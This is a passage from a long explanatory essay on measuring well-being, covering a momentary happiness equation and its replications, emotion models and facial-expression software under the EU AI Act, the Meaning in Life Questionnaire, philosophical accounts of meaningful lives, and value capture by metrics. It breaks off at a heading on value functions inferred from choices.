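The equation explains why the players did not become happier as they won money. They started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but their happiness went from 60 to 54, a fall small enough to be due to chance. By the end, their early winnings had faded from the running totals. The equation also explains why winning nothing can be pleasant. With the weights above, getting £0 lowers happiness by 0.2 if the alternative was winning £2, and raises it by 0.2 if the alternative was losing £2.

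Rutledge and colleagues suggest that an airline could exploit this. Suppose a flight will leave an hour late, and count each hour of delay as −1. Passengers who expected to leave on time get a surprise of −1, which changes their happiness by −0.6. If the airline first announces that the delay will be either one hour or six, with equal probability, the expected value is −3.5. Learning that the delay is only one hour is then a surprise of +2.5. The expectation contributes −1.4 to happiness and the surprise contributes +1.5, for a total of +0.1. The passengers wait an hour in both cases, but in the second they also worry about waiting six. A high happiness rating at the end is therefore weak evidence that an episode went well for the people in it. Even a hedonist would agree, because they would also count the unpleasant minutes between the two announcements.

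### How well it fits

In the first experiment, 26 people played 150 rounds in a brain scanner and gave 63 ratings each. On average, the equation accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in a player's ratings, with a standard deviation of 21 points between players. That is impressive for something as changeable as mood, but the researchers had fitted five parameters to those same ratings. When they used the weights from this experiment to predict ratings in their other experiments, the median figure was just over 23 per cent.

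The players might have been reporting how well they were doing in the game instead of how they felt. To check this, Rutledge and colleagues kept the running total on the screen for 22 players, even while they rated their happiness. The weights were much the same, and once the researchers accounted for the last ten rounds, they could detect no additional effect of total earnings. In another version, with 21 players, half of the gambles ended without showing the result. Choosing a gamble with a good expected value raised happiness even when players didn't see the result, which is fairly direct evidence that expectations matter on their own.

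A smartphone version with 30 rounds and 12 ratings attracted 18,420 unpaid players. The researchers divided them into 92 groups of 200. All three weights were positive in every group, and surprise had a larger weight than expectation in all but one. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that Vanhasbroeck and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 with an analysis plan they had registered in advance, and mostly confirmed the results.

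In a later study, *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had 75 people bet on races between two cars. The game showed the prize for each car, which was random, but the players had to learn from experience which car tended to win. Their happiness followed their surprise at winning or losing much more closely than their surprise at the amount. The size of a prize gave no information about which car to back next, and Blain and Rutledge conclude that feelings may depend more on what people learn about their world than on what they receive. If so, the right definition of "surprise" changes with the situation, and a modeller has to know what the person is trying to learn before filling in the equation.

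The role of expectation is also in doubt. Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues compared several versions of the equation in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (2026). Most of their 163 volunteers in Paris did two of three tasks: a lottery like the original, a general-knowledge quiz and a series of puzzles with no single right answer. The version that did best across the tasks had no term for expectation, so in that version a win gave the same lift whatever the odds. The researchers could only estimate what people expected in the quiz and the puzzles, but they knew the exact odds in the lottery. They have no firm explanation for the finding. It may be because participants made an unrelated choice between seeing the result and rating their mood, or because they rated their mood after every round, which may have kept their attention on the latest result.

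Carrillo and colleagues also compared the best version of the equation with a straight line, in which mood rises or falls steadily over time. The equation did better for 54.1 per cent of the lottery players in the analysis. But they had already left out 17 of the 54 players because their ratings hardly changed, so the equation did better than a straight line for only about 20 of the original 54.

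The volunteers came back two weeks later, so the parameters could be tested as lasting features of a person. In the lottery, the weight on results correlated at 0.49 between the two sessions, and no other parameter correlated significantly. The forgetting factor correlated at only about 0.2 in the other two tasks. A player's average rating, which needs no equation, correlated at 0.55 in the lottery and above 0.7 in the other tasks. If Ruth played the game today, her brother would learn very little from her γ about what it would be in two weeks.

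The baseline also changes. Jangraw, Keren and colleagues (2023), in *A highly replicable decline in mood during rest and simple tasks*, found that people's mood sinks during an experiment even when nothing bad happens. Among 886 people who rested or did a simple task online, mood fell by an estimated 13.8 per cent of the scale in 7.3 minutes. The decline appeared in 19 groups totalling 28,482 people, though it was slower among those who played a phone game. It did not appear among 450 people who could spend seven minutes as they liked. Most of them thought, read the news or stood up, so the freedom to choose probably mattered more than the entertainment. Adding a steady decline to the equation slightly improved its predictions of ratings that the researchers had not used to fit it.

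Adding a term for this drift makes the equation fit better than the original. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, report that the new equation accounted for between 64 and 69 per cent of the variation in three samples of volunteers, and for 47 per cent among 116 patients with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder. People with more depression-specific symptoms reacted less to surprises. This was also true among the patients, with a correlation of −0.22, which means these symptoms accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in how strongly patients reacted. People with more anxiety-specific symptoms reacted more strongly, but the link was weaker and did not appear among the patients.

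Someone who moves the slider in big sweeps will get a large weight on surprise whether or not she feels more than other people do. The same difficulty affects life-satisfaction scores. Wang, Wang and colleagues found no support for this explanation when they checked their results, but they recommend designs that control for it better.

### A rating given during a game

In all these studies the equation predicts a rating, and a rating doesn't guarantee that the system giving it has a feeling. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, gave a text version of the gambling game to four OpenAI language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and asked each how happy it was from 0 to 100. The ratings went up after gains and down after losses. The equation fitted both these ratings and those of a human comparison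 group well, with an average of 0.65 on a measure similar to the share of variation explained. The most obvious difference was that the language models had a higher baseline than people. A program that has learned from human writing how people talk about winning and losing could produce such ratings whether or not it experiences anything. A good fit between the equation and Ruth's ratings would therefore not be a reason to think she has feelings, though there are other reasons to think so.

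The original equation also includes only the player's own money. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016) gave each player a partner and found that unequal results lowered happiness on average, even for the player who got more (*The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*). In two further experiments, reported in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, a player's own latest reward accounted for 16 and 20 per cent of the variation in happiness, and the partner's for 5 and 6 per cent.

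*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) extends the idea beyond money. Its measure of surprise is the difference between the emotional tone a person expected and the tone of each message she wrote to a chatbot. The researchers fitted this version to people who had talked to a chatbot, then used it to predict the average happiness of people who had written in a journal instead, with a correlation of 0.47. So surprise may well matter outside gambling games, but a modeller has to find a new way to measure it for each activity. To use the equation on Ruth's job offer, someone would have to put one number on an evening with her father and another on the evening she had expected, and her brother already had trouble with the first number.

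### Which moments count

Even a perfect equation for momentary happiness would only produce a series of numbers, and somebody would still have to decide how to combine them. Bentham would have added them up, but the colonoscopy patients remembered the procedure mostly by its worst and final moments.

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) showed that people also choose this way. Thirty-two students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which still hurt, but less. When the researchers let them choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

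If the pain is 8 out of 10 throughout the first minute and then falls steadily to 4 over the extra half-minute, the total pain, added up second by second, is 8 × 60 = 480 for the short trial and 480 + 6 × 30 = 660 for the long one. But the average of the worst moment and the last is 8 for the short trial and 6 for the long one, so someone who chooses by that average will pick the long trial, even though it has more pain in total. The happiness equation partly resembles this way of remembering, because it gives recent events more weight. But it gives no extra weight to the worst or best moment, which Rutledge and colleagues put down to the gambles all being fairly similar.

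The students' choice about the cold water is hard to defend, because the extra half-minute gained them only a slightly better memory of an unpleasant experience. If their memories are poor evidence of how much pain they felt, a model that simply follows their choices will give them more pain.

Memories also have effects. In the colonoscopy trial, patients whose procedure had the milder ending were somewhat more likely to come back for a later examination, after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. A person may also live with a bad memory for years. A defender of the felt total can accept this, because remembering is itself an experience, and its unpleasant moments belong in the sum. So the two sides disagree only if a memory, or the course of events it preserves, can matter beyond how it feels.

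The philosopher David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that adding up the good and bad moments in a life leaves out how they are related. Two lives may contain the same amounts of good and bad, but if one improves from a wretched start and the other declines from a happy one, most people think the improving life is better. A hedonist will reply that it only seems better because we imagine looking back on it with satisfaction. That reply is less convincing when the later success gives the earlier struggle meaning, as when a difficult year with a sick parent ends in a reconciliation.

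The felt total therefore seems a better guide to short pains, which have no story worth preserving, than to years of someone's life. Kahneman moved away from relying on it alone. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he held that an account of well-being must consider both how people feel as they live and what they want for their lives, including how they will remember them. If an app asked Ruth every evening how she felt, it might record a dull or anxious year with her father, even though ten years later she might be more glad of that year than of any other.

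### Two coordinates for an emotion

A happiness slider has one dimension, but moods differ in more than one way. In *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (1980), the psychologist James Russell arranged feelings in a circle on two axes, one running from unpleasant to pleasant and the other, arousal, from sleepy to agitated. Excitement is pleasant with high arousal, contentment pleasant with low arousal, fear unpleasant with high arousal, and gloom unpleasant with low arousal.

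The second coordinate can change the interpretation of a result. In *Emotions and individual differences shape human foraging under threat*, people's ratings of both excitement and stress fell as the task went on. The researchers take this as a sign that arousal was falling, not pleasant feeling as such. The drop in excitement alone looks like the decline in mood that Jangraw and colleagues found, and a single happiness slider could not have distinguished the two.

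Two coordinates are still too few to tell many emotions apart. Suppose Ruth has taken the job, and her evenings in the new flat rate −0.7 for pleasantness and −0.4 for arousal, on scales from −1 to 1. She might be homesick, or, if her father had died in the spring, she might be grieving, with the same coordinates. A train ticket might help if she misses a place she could go back to, but it would do nothing for her grief over a person she cannot get back. A model that contains only the coordinates could therefore be right about how bad she feels but useless to anyone who wants to help her.

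Adding more axes would not obviously solve this, because the axes leave out what the emotion is about. *Simulation of Human and Artificial Emotion (SHArE)* (2020), a theoretical paper, proposes a way to include it in the mathematics. It describes an emotion by how strongly a person perceives each thing involved, how good or bad each thing is for what she values, and which things she connects with each other. Anger then requires at least two things, such as a goal and a person blocking it. This is a sensible list of what the coordinates leave out, but the values in it are still hard to measure, and the paper does not test the scheme on anyone's emotions.

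Defenders of the coordinates can answer that pleasantness and arousal were only ever meant to describe part of an emotion. Russell later treated them as an ingredient of every emotion, to which a person adds her understanding of what is going on. This defence is fair for the coordinates as a model of how someone feels in general. Whether and how the rest of an emotion could be measured depends on what emotions are.

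The philosophers Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum hold that an emotion is a kind of judgement. For Nussbaum, to grieve is to judge that someone very important to one's own life is gone for good. This view easily explains how grief and homesickness differ, and it implies that Ruth's emotions contain information about what she values. The usual objection is that people can have an emotion while rejecting the judgement. A passenger may be terrified during take-off while sincerely believing that flying is safe. Babies and dogs also seem to feel fear without making much of a judgement. Defenders answer that the judgement need not be in words and can conflict with a person's other beliefs, but a looser notion of judgement explains less.

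Paul Ekman thought that a few emotions, including anger, fear and disgust, are basic programmes that evolution has built into everyone. When something sets off one of these programmes, typical changes in the body and face follow. On this view, a camera might detect an emotion without any information about the person's beliefs. Ekman and Wallace Friesen read short stories to Fore people in New Guinea, who had little contact with outsiders, and asked them to match each story to a photograph of a face. The Fore mostly picked the faces that Ekman's theory predicted, though they had trouble telling fear from surprise.

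Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist, argues that no such programmes exist. In her theory, the brain constructs each emotion as it happens, using learned concepts to make sense of the state of the body and the situation. A racing heart may become fear on a cliff and excitement at a concert. If she is right, anger is a varied collection of episodes that people have learned to group together, and there is no reason to expect angry people to all make the same face. Her critics point out that many animal species show similar defensive behaviour, which suggests that at least some of the machinery is older than human concepts. Barrett can accept that old circuits for freezing or fleeing exist but deny that they amount to fear. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as fear, but data can help resolve the dispute over faces.

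### What a face shows

Software that reads emotions from faces usually locates the eyebrows, mouth and other features, then applies a label such as "happy" or "angry". In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and Human Identity*, Rosalind Picard, who founded the field of emotion-related computing, explains that a programmer trains a mathematical function to output "smile" for pictures of smiles. The function has no feelings and no knowledge of what a smile is, and it may fail completely with a different camera. Even if it never failed, going from "smile" to "happy" would still require evidence about people.

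Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), who started with different views on the nature of emotion, reviewed that evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They asked whether people in a given emotional state usually make the expected face (reliability), whether they make it only in that state (specificity), and whether both hold across cultures and situations (generalisability). They also asked whether there was independent evidence of what the people were feeling (validity). They concluded that people sometimes smile when happy and scowl when angry, more often than chance would predict, but that the link is too loose to infer an emotion from a face alone. In the studies they drew on, angry people scowled in roughly 30 per cent of cases.

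Suppose an office worker is angry for 50 minutes out of every 1,000 and scowls in 30 per cent of them, or 15 minutes. Suppose she also scowls in 4 per cent of the other 950 minutes, or 38 minutes, because she is concentrating or the sun is in her eyes. Software that detected every scowl and labelled it anger would be right in 15 of those 53 minutes, or 28 per cent. It would also miss 35 of the 50 angry minutes. Only the 30 per cent comes from the review, but the result would be similar for any fairly rare emotion and any expression with several causes.

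*Mapping the Passions* (Cowen, Sauter and colleagues, 2019) argues that the review used the wrong test, because most of the studies looked for six emotions and one fixed face for each, which captures only a small part of what people express. People also use their voice, posture and gaze, and a richer set of categories might reveal regularities that studies of six faces miss. This is a good objection to the claim that expressions carry little information, but it does not support software that relies on the six faces, as many commercial products have.

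Cowen and a different team then looked for such regularities by using software to examine about six million videos from 144 countries (*Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide*, 2021). Sixteen kinds of expression tended to occur in similar situations, such as fireworks, weddings or sport, in different parts of the world, and about 70 per cent of these associations held across twelve regions. That counts against the idea that expressions vary without any common pattern. But the software had learned its categories from the judgements of English-speaking raters in India. Nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt, so the results don't show whether a bride smiled because she was happy or because someone was filming her.

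Other results from the same year favour the sceptics. Le Mau and colleagues, including Barrett, analysed photographs of professional actors acting out detailed scenarios. The actors portrayed only three of thirteen categories of emotion (fear, happiness and surprise) with even moderate consistency. These were performances, so they show what skilled people think an emotion looks like, but performers would probably exaggerate any standard expression rather than abandon it.

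Together, these findings support using software to make rough claims about groups, such as that people in one set of videos smile more than people in another. They give little support for claims about what Ruth is feeling in a particular meeting. Even a correct label would have the same limitation as the two coordinates, because "sad" does not show what she is sad about.

### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems to infer people's emotions at work and in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In other settings, such as shops, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk and imposes duties that take effect later than the ban.

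The Act's preamble gives two kinds of reason. The first is scientific, and its wording closely follows the 2019 review in citing limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. The second is the imbalance of power between employers and workers or between schools and pupils. This second reason would still apply if the technology improved, because an employer whose software could accurately detect resentment would arguably be more of a threat to its staff than one whose software was unreliable.

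Whether the ban applies depends on what a system infers and from what data. A program may detect that someone is smiling, so long as nobody uses it to conclude that she is happy. Pain and tiredness do not count as emotions under the Act, so the ban does not cover a system that detects when a pilot is getting drowsy. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 extend the protection to job applicants, but limit the ban to inferences from biometric data such as faces, voices and typing rhythm. If the firm that wants Ruth were in the EU, it could not use software to infer from the video of her interview whether she was excited about the job, but this ban would not stop it from using software to infer that from the wording of her emails.

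## The Meaning in Life Questionnaire

Ruth might find a year of looking after her father dull and anxious, yet still see it as one of the most meaningful of her life. Psychologists have tried to measure this sense of meaning since the 1960s, but their early scales did not clearly distinguish it from happiness. In *The Meaning in Life Questionnaire*, Steger, Frazier and colleagues (2006) tried to separate the two with ten short statements. Other researchers have since translated the questionnaire into Chinese and Polish, and given it to groups including students and cancer patients.

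Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("absolutely untrue") to 7 ("absolutely true"). Five statements, such as "My life has a clear sense of purpose", form a scale for the presence of meaning. The other five, such as "I am seeking a purpose or mission for my life", form a scale for the search for meaning. One presence statement, "My life has no clear purpose", counts in reverse, so a 2 becomes a 6. If Ruth gives it a 2 and gives the other four presence statements 6, 6, 6 and 5, she scores 29 for presence, on a scale from 5 to 35. The American students in the original studies averaged about 24.

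The two scales are separate because people who already find their lives meaningful may still be looking for more. For example, someone may get a lot of meaning from training for her first marathon, and want something new once she has run it, without feeling that her life is empty. Among the American students, those who searched harder reported only slightly less meaning than the rest.

Steger and colleagues define meaning as the sense people make of their existence and the significance they feel it has. They let respondents decide what counts as meaningful. An older test had particular values built in, such as excitement and responsibility, so people who didn't share them could not score well, however meaningful they found their lives.

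### How well the scale works

The researchers began with 83 statements and discarded those that were unclear or referred to mood. They gave the remaining 44 to 151 students and looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer alike. They found two large groups, one about having meaning and the other about looking for it. The final ten statements each belonged clearly to one group, and the same pattern appeared in later samples.

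They then compared the presence scale with two older scales, the Purpose in Life Test and the Life Regard Index. Seventy students in Minneapolis completed all three twice, a month apart. Each student's friends and relatives also filled them in, answering as they thought the student would. The table gives the average correlations.

| Scale | With satisfaction, self-esteem and optimism | With friends' and relatives' answers | With the same person's answers a month later |
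|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of meaning | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Purpose in Life Test | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Life Regard Index | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The new scale did better in the first column. The older scales included statements about having considered suicide or feeling good about one's life, which a depressed person would answer gloomily whatever she thought about meaning. But the new scale did worse in the other two columns. Friends may find it easier to tell whether someone is cheerful than whether she finds her life meaningful. The friends' answers had a correlation of 0.34 with the students' own and so account for only about 12 per cent of the variation in them. Ruth's brother would therefore probably be a poor judge of her score.

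Steger and colleagues also had students rank ten kinds of value, including pleasure, power, tradition and benevolence. The rankings were unrelated to the presence score, so students who put pleasure first were about as likely to find their lives meaningful as those who put benevolence first. The researchers count this in the scale's favour because they wanted it to be neutral between values.

Psychologists now commonly divide felt meaning into three parts, as *Beyond the Search for Meaning* (King et al., 2016) does. Coherence is the sense that one's life is comprehensible, purpose is having aims that direct it, and significance is the sense that it matters. Steger adopted this division in a 2016 article with Frank Martela. His earlier scale covers the three parts unevenly, because three of its five presence statements contain the word "purpose" and none is plainly about mattering. Ruth's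 father might feel that his life makes sense and matters a great deal to his children, but have no particular aims left at 81. If he gave 6 to the two statements about understanding and the equivalent of 3 to the three about purpose, he would score 21, which is below the average student's score.

### Good moods and meaningful lives

People still consult their mood when they answer, even with the statements about mood removed. In *Positive Affect and the Experience of Meaning in Life*, King, Hicks and colleagues (2006) had students read a story meant to put them in a good, bad or neutral mood. The students then rated three statements from older scales, including one that their existence was purposeful and meaningful. Before giving their ratings, half the students read a warning that the story might have affected their mood.

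Among students who got no warning, those in a good mood rated their lives as more meaningful than the others did. The warning removed this difference, which suggests that unwarned students had treated their good mood as evidence about their lives. The effect was small. The combination of mood and warning accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. The statements came from other questionnaires, but they are so similar to Steger's that mood probably affects answers to his too.

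King and colleagues also asked people to keep a diary. Being in a good mood on a given day was the best predictor of finding that day meaningful. When they later rated their lives as a whole, their average mood over the preceding weeks predicted the rating better than the average meaningfulness of their days did.

But good moods do not make everything seem meaningful. In another of the studies, 99 students were given a passage on a theme such as the connectedness of all human beings. Some read it carefully, while others counted the letter *e*, working backwards so that they wouldn't take in the content. Students in better moods found the reading more meaningful, and the counting less meaningful, than students in worse moods did. King and colleagues suggest that a good mood makes people more sensitive to whether an activity has meaning. The researchers also tried to change the students' moods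 but failed, possibly because there was a heat wave and the room had no air conditioning. They could therefore only measure the students' moods, which makes this evidence weaker than the evidence from the stories.

Whether the influence of mood is an error depends on what the scale is meant to measure. It is an error if the scale is meant to measure Ruth's considered judgement of her life, because people stop relying on their mood once someone points it out. But her mood may be part of what the scale should measure if the aim is to record how meaningful her life feels to her this evening. Hicks et al. (2010) assume that people are strongly motivated to see their lives as meaningful, and propose that they turn to their good moods for support when something reminds them of loneliness. If that is right, Ruth's score in her first lonely month in a new town could depend heavily on whether something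 minor, such as a good lunch, had put her in a good mood.

### The same questions in China and America

*Positive childhood experiences and life satisfaction among Chinese college students* reports a correlation of 0.716 between presence and search, whereas Western samples typically show a negative one. According to the study, looking for meaning does not imply lacking it in cultures where people see themselves mainly as members of a family or group. In a 2008 paper, Steger and Japanese colleagues similarly found a positive relationship among young adults in Japan and a negative one among those in the United States.

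How people answer questionnaires may explain part of the Chinese result. Agreeing with nine of the ten statements raises the score, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will score high on both scales. A high search score may mean discontent in Minneapolis and something closer to diligence in Guiyang, or it may partly reflect this tendency to agree.

Some evidence suggests that the questionnaire works consistently within China. In *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the meaning in life questionnaire*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2022) gave it to 328 Chinese students four times over a year and found that the statements related to the two scales in the same way each time. This supports comparing a student's scores with her own from a year earlier, but not with an American's, which may mean something different, as with life-satisfaction scores. Another Chinese version, used with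 cancer patients in *The mediating role of meaning in life*, omits one search statement because students' answers to it were related to both scales.

Some researchers add the two scales together. The study of Chinese students combines them into a single resource, and *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, a Polish study, treats a higher total as a greater sense of meaning. On the original scales, someone who scores 30 for presence and 10 for search gets the same total as someone with the reverse, though the first is content with the meaning she has and the second may be desperate to find some. Adding the scales makes some sense where they rise and fall together, but elsewhere it discards the distinction the questionnaire was designed to make.

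### Sisyphus learns to love his stone

Even a perfect measure of felt meaning would not show whether a life that feels meaningful is meaningful. The philosopher Richard Taylor concluded that a meaningful life needs nothing more than the person's own will to do what she is doing. In *Good and Evil* (1970), he starts from the myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a stone up a hill forever, only for it to roll down each time. In one of Taylor's two variations, the stones stay at the top and Sisyphus builds a beautiful temple out of them. In the other, they still roll down, but the gods take pity on him and put a substance in his veins that makes him want only to roll stones.

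The second change leaves the world outside Sisyphus as it was, but now he has the life he wants. Taylor argues that the temple would help him less than one might expect, because once he had finished it he would face an eternity of boredom. He concludes that the meaning of a life comes from within the person living it. Taylor's contented Sisyphus would probably score close to 35 for presence.

Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, agrees with Taylor that a life someone finds boring or alien is not meaningful. But she adds that the things a person loves must be worth loving, and that the person must actively engage with them. She writes that "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness." Admiring good music from a distance is not enough, nor is devotion to something worthless. Hauskeller (2016), in *Susan Wolf on Meaning in Life*, reports her view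 that a Sisyphus completely fulfilled by rolling his stone would still lack something.

Wolf argues partly from how people act when they care about something. She visits her brother in hospital, though the hour is depressing, and loses sleep to sew her daughter a butterfly costume. She does these things for their sake, not for her own benefit or out of duty. She struggles with a philosophical article because she wants to get the argument right. In each case, she is responding to a value she takes to exist outside herself, and she could be wrong about it. Someone who gives up her career and friends for a man who doesn't deserve her has made this kind of mistake, however strong her love.

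Wolf also observes that people use the word "meaningful" differently for themselves and for others. Someone who complains that his own life lacks meaning is usually describing how it feels. But when people name especially meaningful lives, they think of Gandhi or Einstein because of what those lives were about, not how happy the men were. Respondents judge only their own lives, so the questionnaire may capture the first use much better than the second.

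Suppose Colin, who has inherited enough money never to work, spends all day on crosswords and loves them. He gives the same answers as Ruth, so both score 29 for presence, although she was thinking of her father and her laboratory and he was thinking of his puzzles. On Wolf's view, Ruth's life is meaningful to the extent that her research and her care for her father are worth her devotion. Wolf does not think crosswords make a life like Colin's meaningful, and uses endless crosswords as an example of an activity that doesn't. On Richard Taylor's view, nothing in the example gives us a reason to rank one life above the other.

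In *Meaning in Life* (2013), Thaddeus Metz holds that a life gains meaning when a person uses her reason in ways that engage positively with the fundamental conditions of human existence, which are the conditions that much else in human life depends on. Great moral, scientific and artistic achievements are the clearest examples. She doesn't have to enjoy what she does. Metz thinks that volunteering to be bored so that many others won't be can add meaning to a person's life even if she hates every minute. Such a volunteer might score very low on the questionnaire's presence scale. Wolf would take a low score as some evidence that the volunteer's life lacked meaning, because Wolf thinks meaning requires a person to be attracted to what she does as well as the activity to be worthwhile, but on Metz's account her life could still have a good deal of meaning.

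Subjectivists answer that Wolf and Metz still have to explain what makes an activity worthwhile. A chess champion and a crossword addict both solve puzzles that nobody needs to solve, and counting only one of these activities as worthwhile may just reflect the tastes of educated people. Harry Frankfurt, whom Wolf discusses in a note, agrees with her that love is essential to a meaningful life but denies that what we love must be worthy. A subjectivist can also explain away the intuition about Sisyphus. We may be imagining how bored we would be in his place, or objecting to the gods' tampering with his desires, and neither reaction shows that rolling stones is worthless to someone who loves it.

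That answer works better for Colin than for people whose devotion rests on a mistake. According to MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), an earlier essay by Wolf gives the example of devotion to a relationship that turns out to be a fraud. A woman who learned that she had been deceived for thirty years would hardly say that those years were as meaningful as she had thought. A subjectivist can accept this, because the woman cared about being loved and was not, so the years fell short by her own standard. But then even many subjectivists need to know whether she was loved, and her answers to the questionnaire cannot settle that.

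Psychologists can accept nearly all of Wolf's argument, since Steger and colleagues present the questionnaire as a subjective measure and acknowledge that it leaves open what people are considering when they answer. Felt meaning is still worth measuring, because people who lack it are more likely to be depressed. Wolf's argument is an objection only to taking a higher score to mean a more meaningful life. It does raise a question about two of the presence statements, though, which are about understanding one's life's meaning and having a good sense of what makes one's life meaningful. If Wolf is right, Colin can sincerely agree with both and still be wrong, so it is safest to read his answers as a record of what he believes about his life.

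### The experience machine

Robert Nozick asked whether feelings are enough in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked. She would float in a tank with electrodes on her brain, convinced she was writing a great novel or making a friend. If only experiences mattered, she would have every reason to plug in for life. Nozick thought most of us would refuse, because we want to be a certain kind of person, to be in contact with reality, and to do certain things rather than only seem to do them.

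If Ruth were in the machine and believed that she ran a laboratory and saw her father every evening, she would still score 29. The argument therefore applies to the presence scale as much as to happiness ratings. Many philosophers have considered the argument close to a refutation of hedonism, but people might also refuse the machine for more mundane reasons, such as fear that it would break down or reluctance to give up a familiar life.

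Felipe De Brigard tested the last possibility in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine and could now leave. When told nothing about their real life, 46 per cent chose to stay, and 87 per cent did when told they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail. Half chose to stay even when told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people cared about reality above all, far more should have left.

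In a 2014 study, Dan Weijers tried to remove the familiar option. When participants were given Nozick's original offer, 84 per cent refused it. Others chose for a stranger who had unknowingly spent about half his life in a machine and had most of his best experiences there. Just over half chose the machine for him. Attachment to the status quo therefore seems to explain much of the usual refusal, but it does not explain all of it, because nearly half still preferred reality for the stranger although they knew he would enjoy it less.

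A hedonist can reply that these are only preferences, and that people may prefer things that do them no good. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes the refusal as proof that something besides experience is good for a person. It is less useful for defending a score for felt meaning as a measure of what people want, because many people want things that no feeling can guarantee.

### Putting a value into words

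The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argues that people partly make their values by articulating them. The discussion so far has assumed instead that Ruth has values before anybody asks about them, and that a questionnaire either captures them or doesn't. In essays collected in *Human Agency and Language* (1985), Taylor points out that people weigh their desires by strength and also judge some to be worthier than others, as brave or cowardly, generous or petty. In his account, these judgements begin as a vague sense of what is important. People try to be faithful to that sense when they put it into words, but doing so also changes it.

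Suppose Ruth has always told people that she stays in town out of duty. Talking to her brother one night, she says for the first time that she stays because these are the last years she can get to know her father. This new description changes what the evenings mean to her and what she would be giving up, so she has not simply reported a fact that was already fully there. It may also help her choose between the salary and the evenings, even if, as some philosophers believe, such different goods cannot be ranked.

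Taylor thinks people can still be wrong about their values, because describing a value doesn't automatically make the description true. Some descriptions distort what a person cares about, and she may later recognise that she was deceiving herself. If Ruth is staying because she is afraid of a new job, what she says about her father won't change that. A person's values are therefore partly fixed and partly changed by how she describes them, which makes them difficult to measure.

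The questionnaire opens with an instruction to think about what makes your life feel important. For someone who seldom thinks about this, answering may involve putting some of it into words. If her score has changed a month later, the difference could be measurement error or a real change that the first questionnaire helped bring about. A correlation of 0.70 between two sessions is consistent with either explanation.

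Someone may also adopt a description of her values that another person or an institution has written. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes two of the travellers on a European holiday, who wore Fitbits to count their steps and skipped the opera and cancelled dinners because they had not walked enough that day. He suspects that they never decided that steps were more important than art or friendship. Steps had a clear number attached, and art and friendship had nothing comparable.

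Nguyen calls this value capture. A person whose values are rich or still forming encounters a simplified version of them, often a metric, which comes to dominate her decisions without her adapting it to her own life. She may not notice, because she can go on describing her values in the old terms. For example, an academic may say all his life that he cares about understanding, but judge every article he writes by how often others cite it.

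His main example comes from two sociologists, Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the ranking of American law schools by *US News and World Report*. Before the ranking existed, schools had different missions, and applicants had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most applicants seemed simply to want the highest-ranked school that would admit them. Some had practical reasons, since employers also look at the ranking, but the sociologists found that a majority seemed to care about it for its own sake.

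Nguyen accepts the obvious objections that everybody gets values from somewhere else and that many people buy a Fitbit precisely because they want it to motivate them. He objects that value capture stops people from adjusting borrowed values to fit themselves, as they normally do using feedback such as boredom or delight. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to climb ever harder routes, the standard measure of success, and it made him miserable. He flourished once he began to look for elegant routes and climb them gracefully. Someone captured by the difficulty scale would have kept trying harder routes or given up. Nguyen does not think value capture is always wrong, because a ready-made value saves time and effort, but he thinks people tend to overlook what they lose by it.

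Metrics are harmless in this respect as long as they remain proxies under a person's control. A walker who counts her steps for a few months can stop counting if she doesn't feel any healthier. Nguyen's book *The Score*, published in January 2026, takes up the related puzzle of why scoring systems give so much joy in games but are so draining in official rankings (University of Utah, *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen’s New Book ‘The Score’ Shines Light*, 2026).

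The Meaning in Life Questionnaire is less likely than a step counter to displace a person's values, because respondents supply their own idea of what is meaningful. The risk grows when someone has a reason to raise the score. Steger and colleagues suggest that counsellors use the questionnaire to assess the results of therapy, and a clinic that judged its counsellors by their clients' scores might reward those who merely cheered their clients up before the final session. Individuals could also start trying to raise their own scores. If Ruth checked her presence score every month and wanted it to rise, she would have a reason to look for a clear mission, since most of the statements are about purpose. She would have less reason to keep up activities with no particular purpose, such as the long Sunday walk with her father.

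## A value function inferred from a person's choices

People can inflate their scores on a questionnaire by giving higher answers. Choices are harder to inflate, because if Ruth turns down a job at nearly twice her salary, she goes without the money. Many computer scientists now follow economists in inferring people's values from their choices. The result is a value function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how much a person values it. Economists call it a utility function, and computer scientists call it a reward function.

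### What the numbers record

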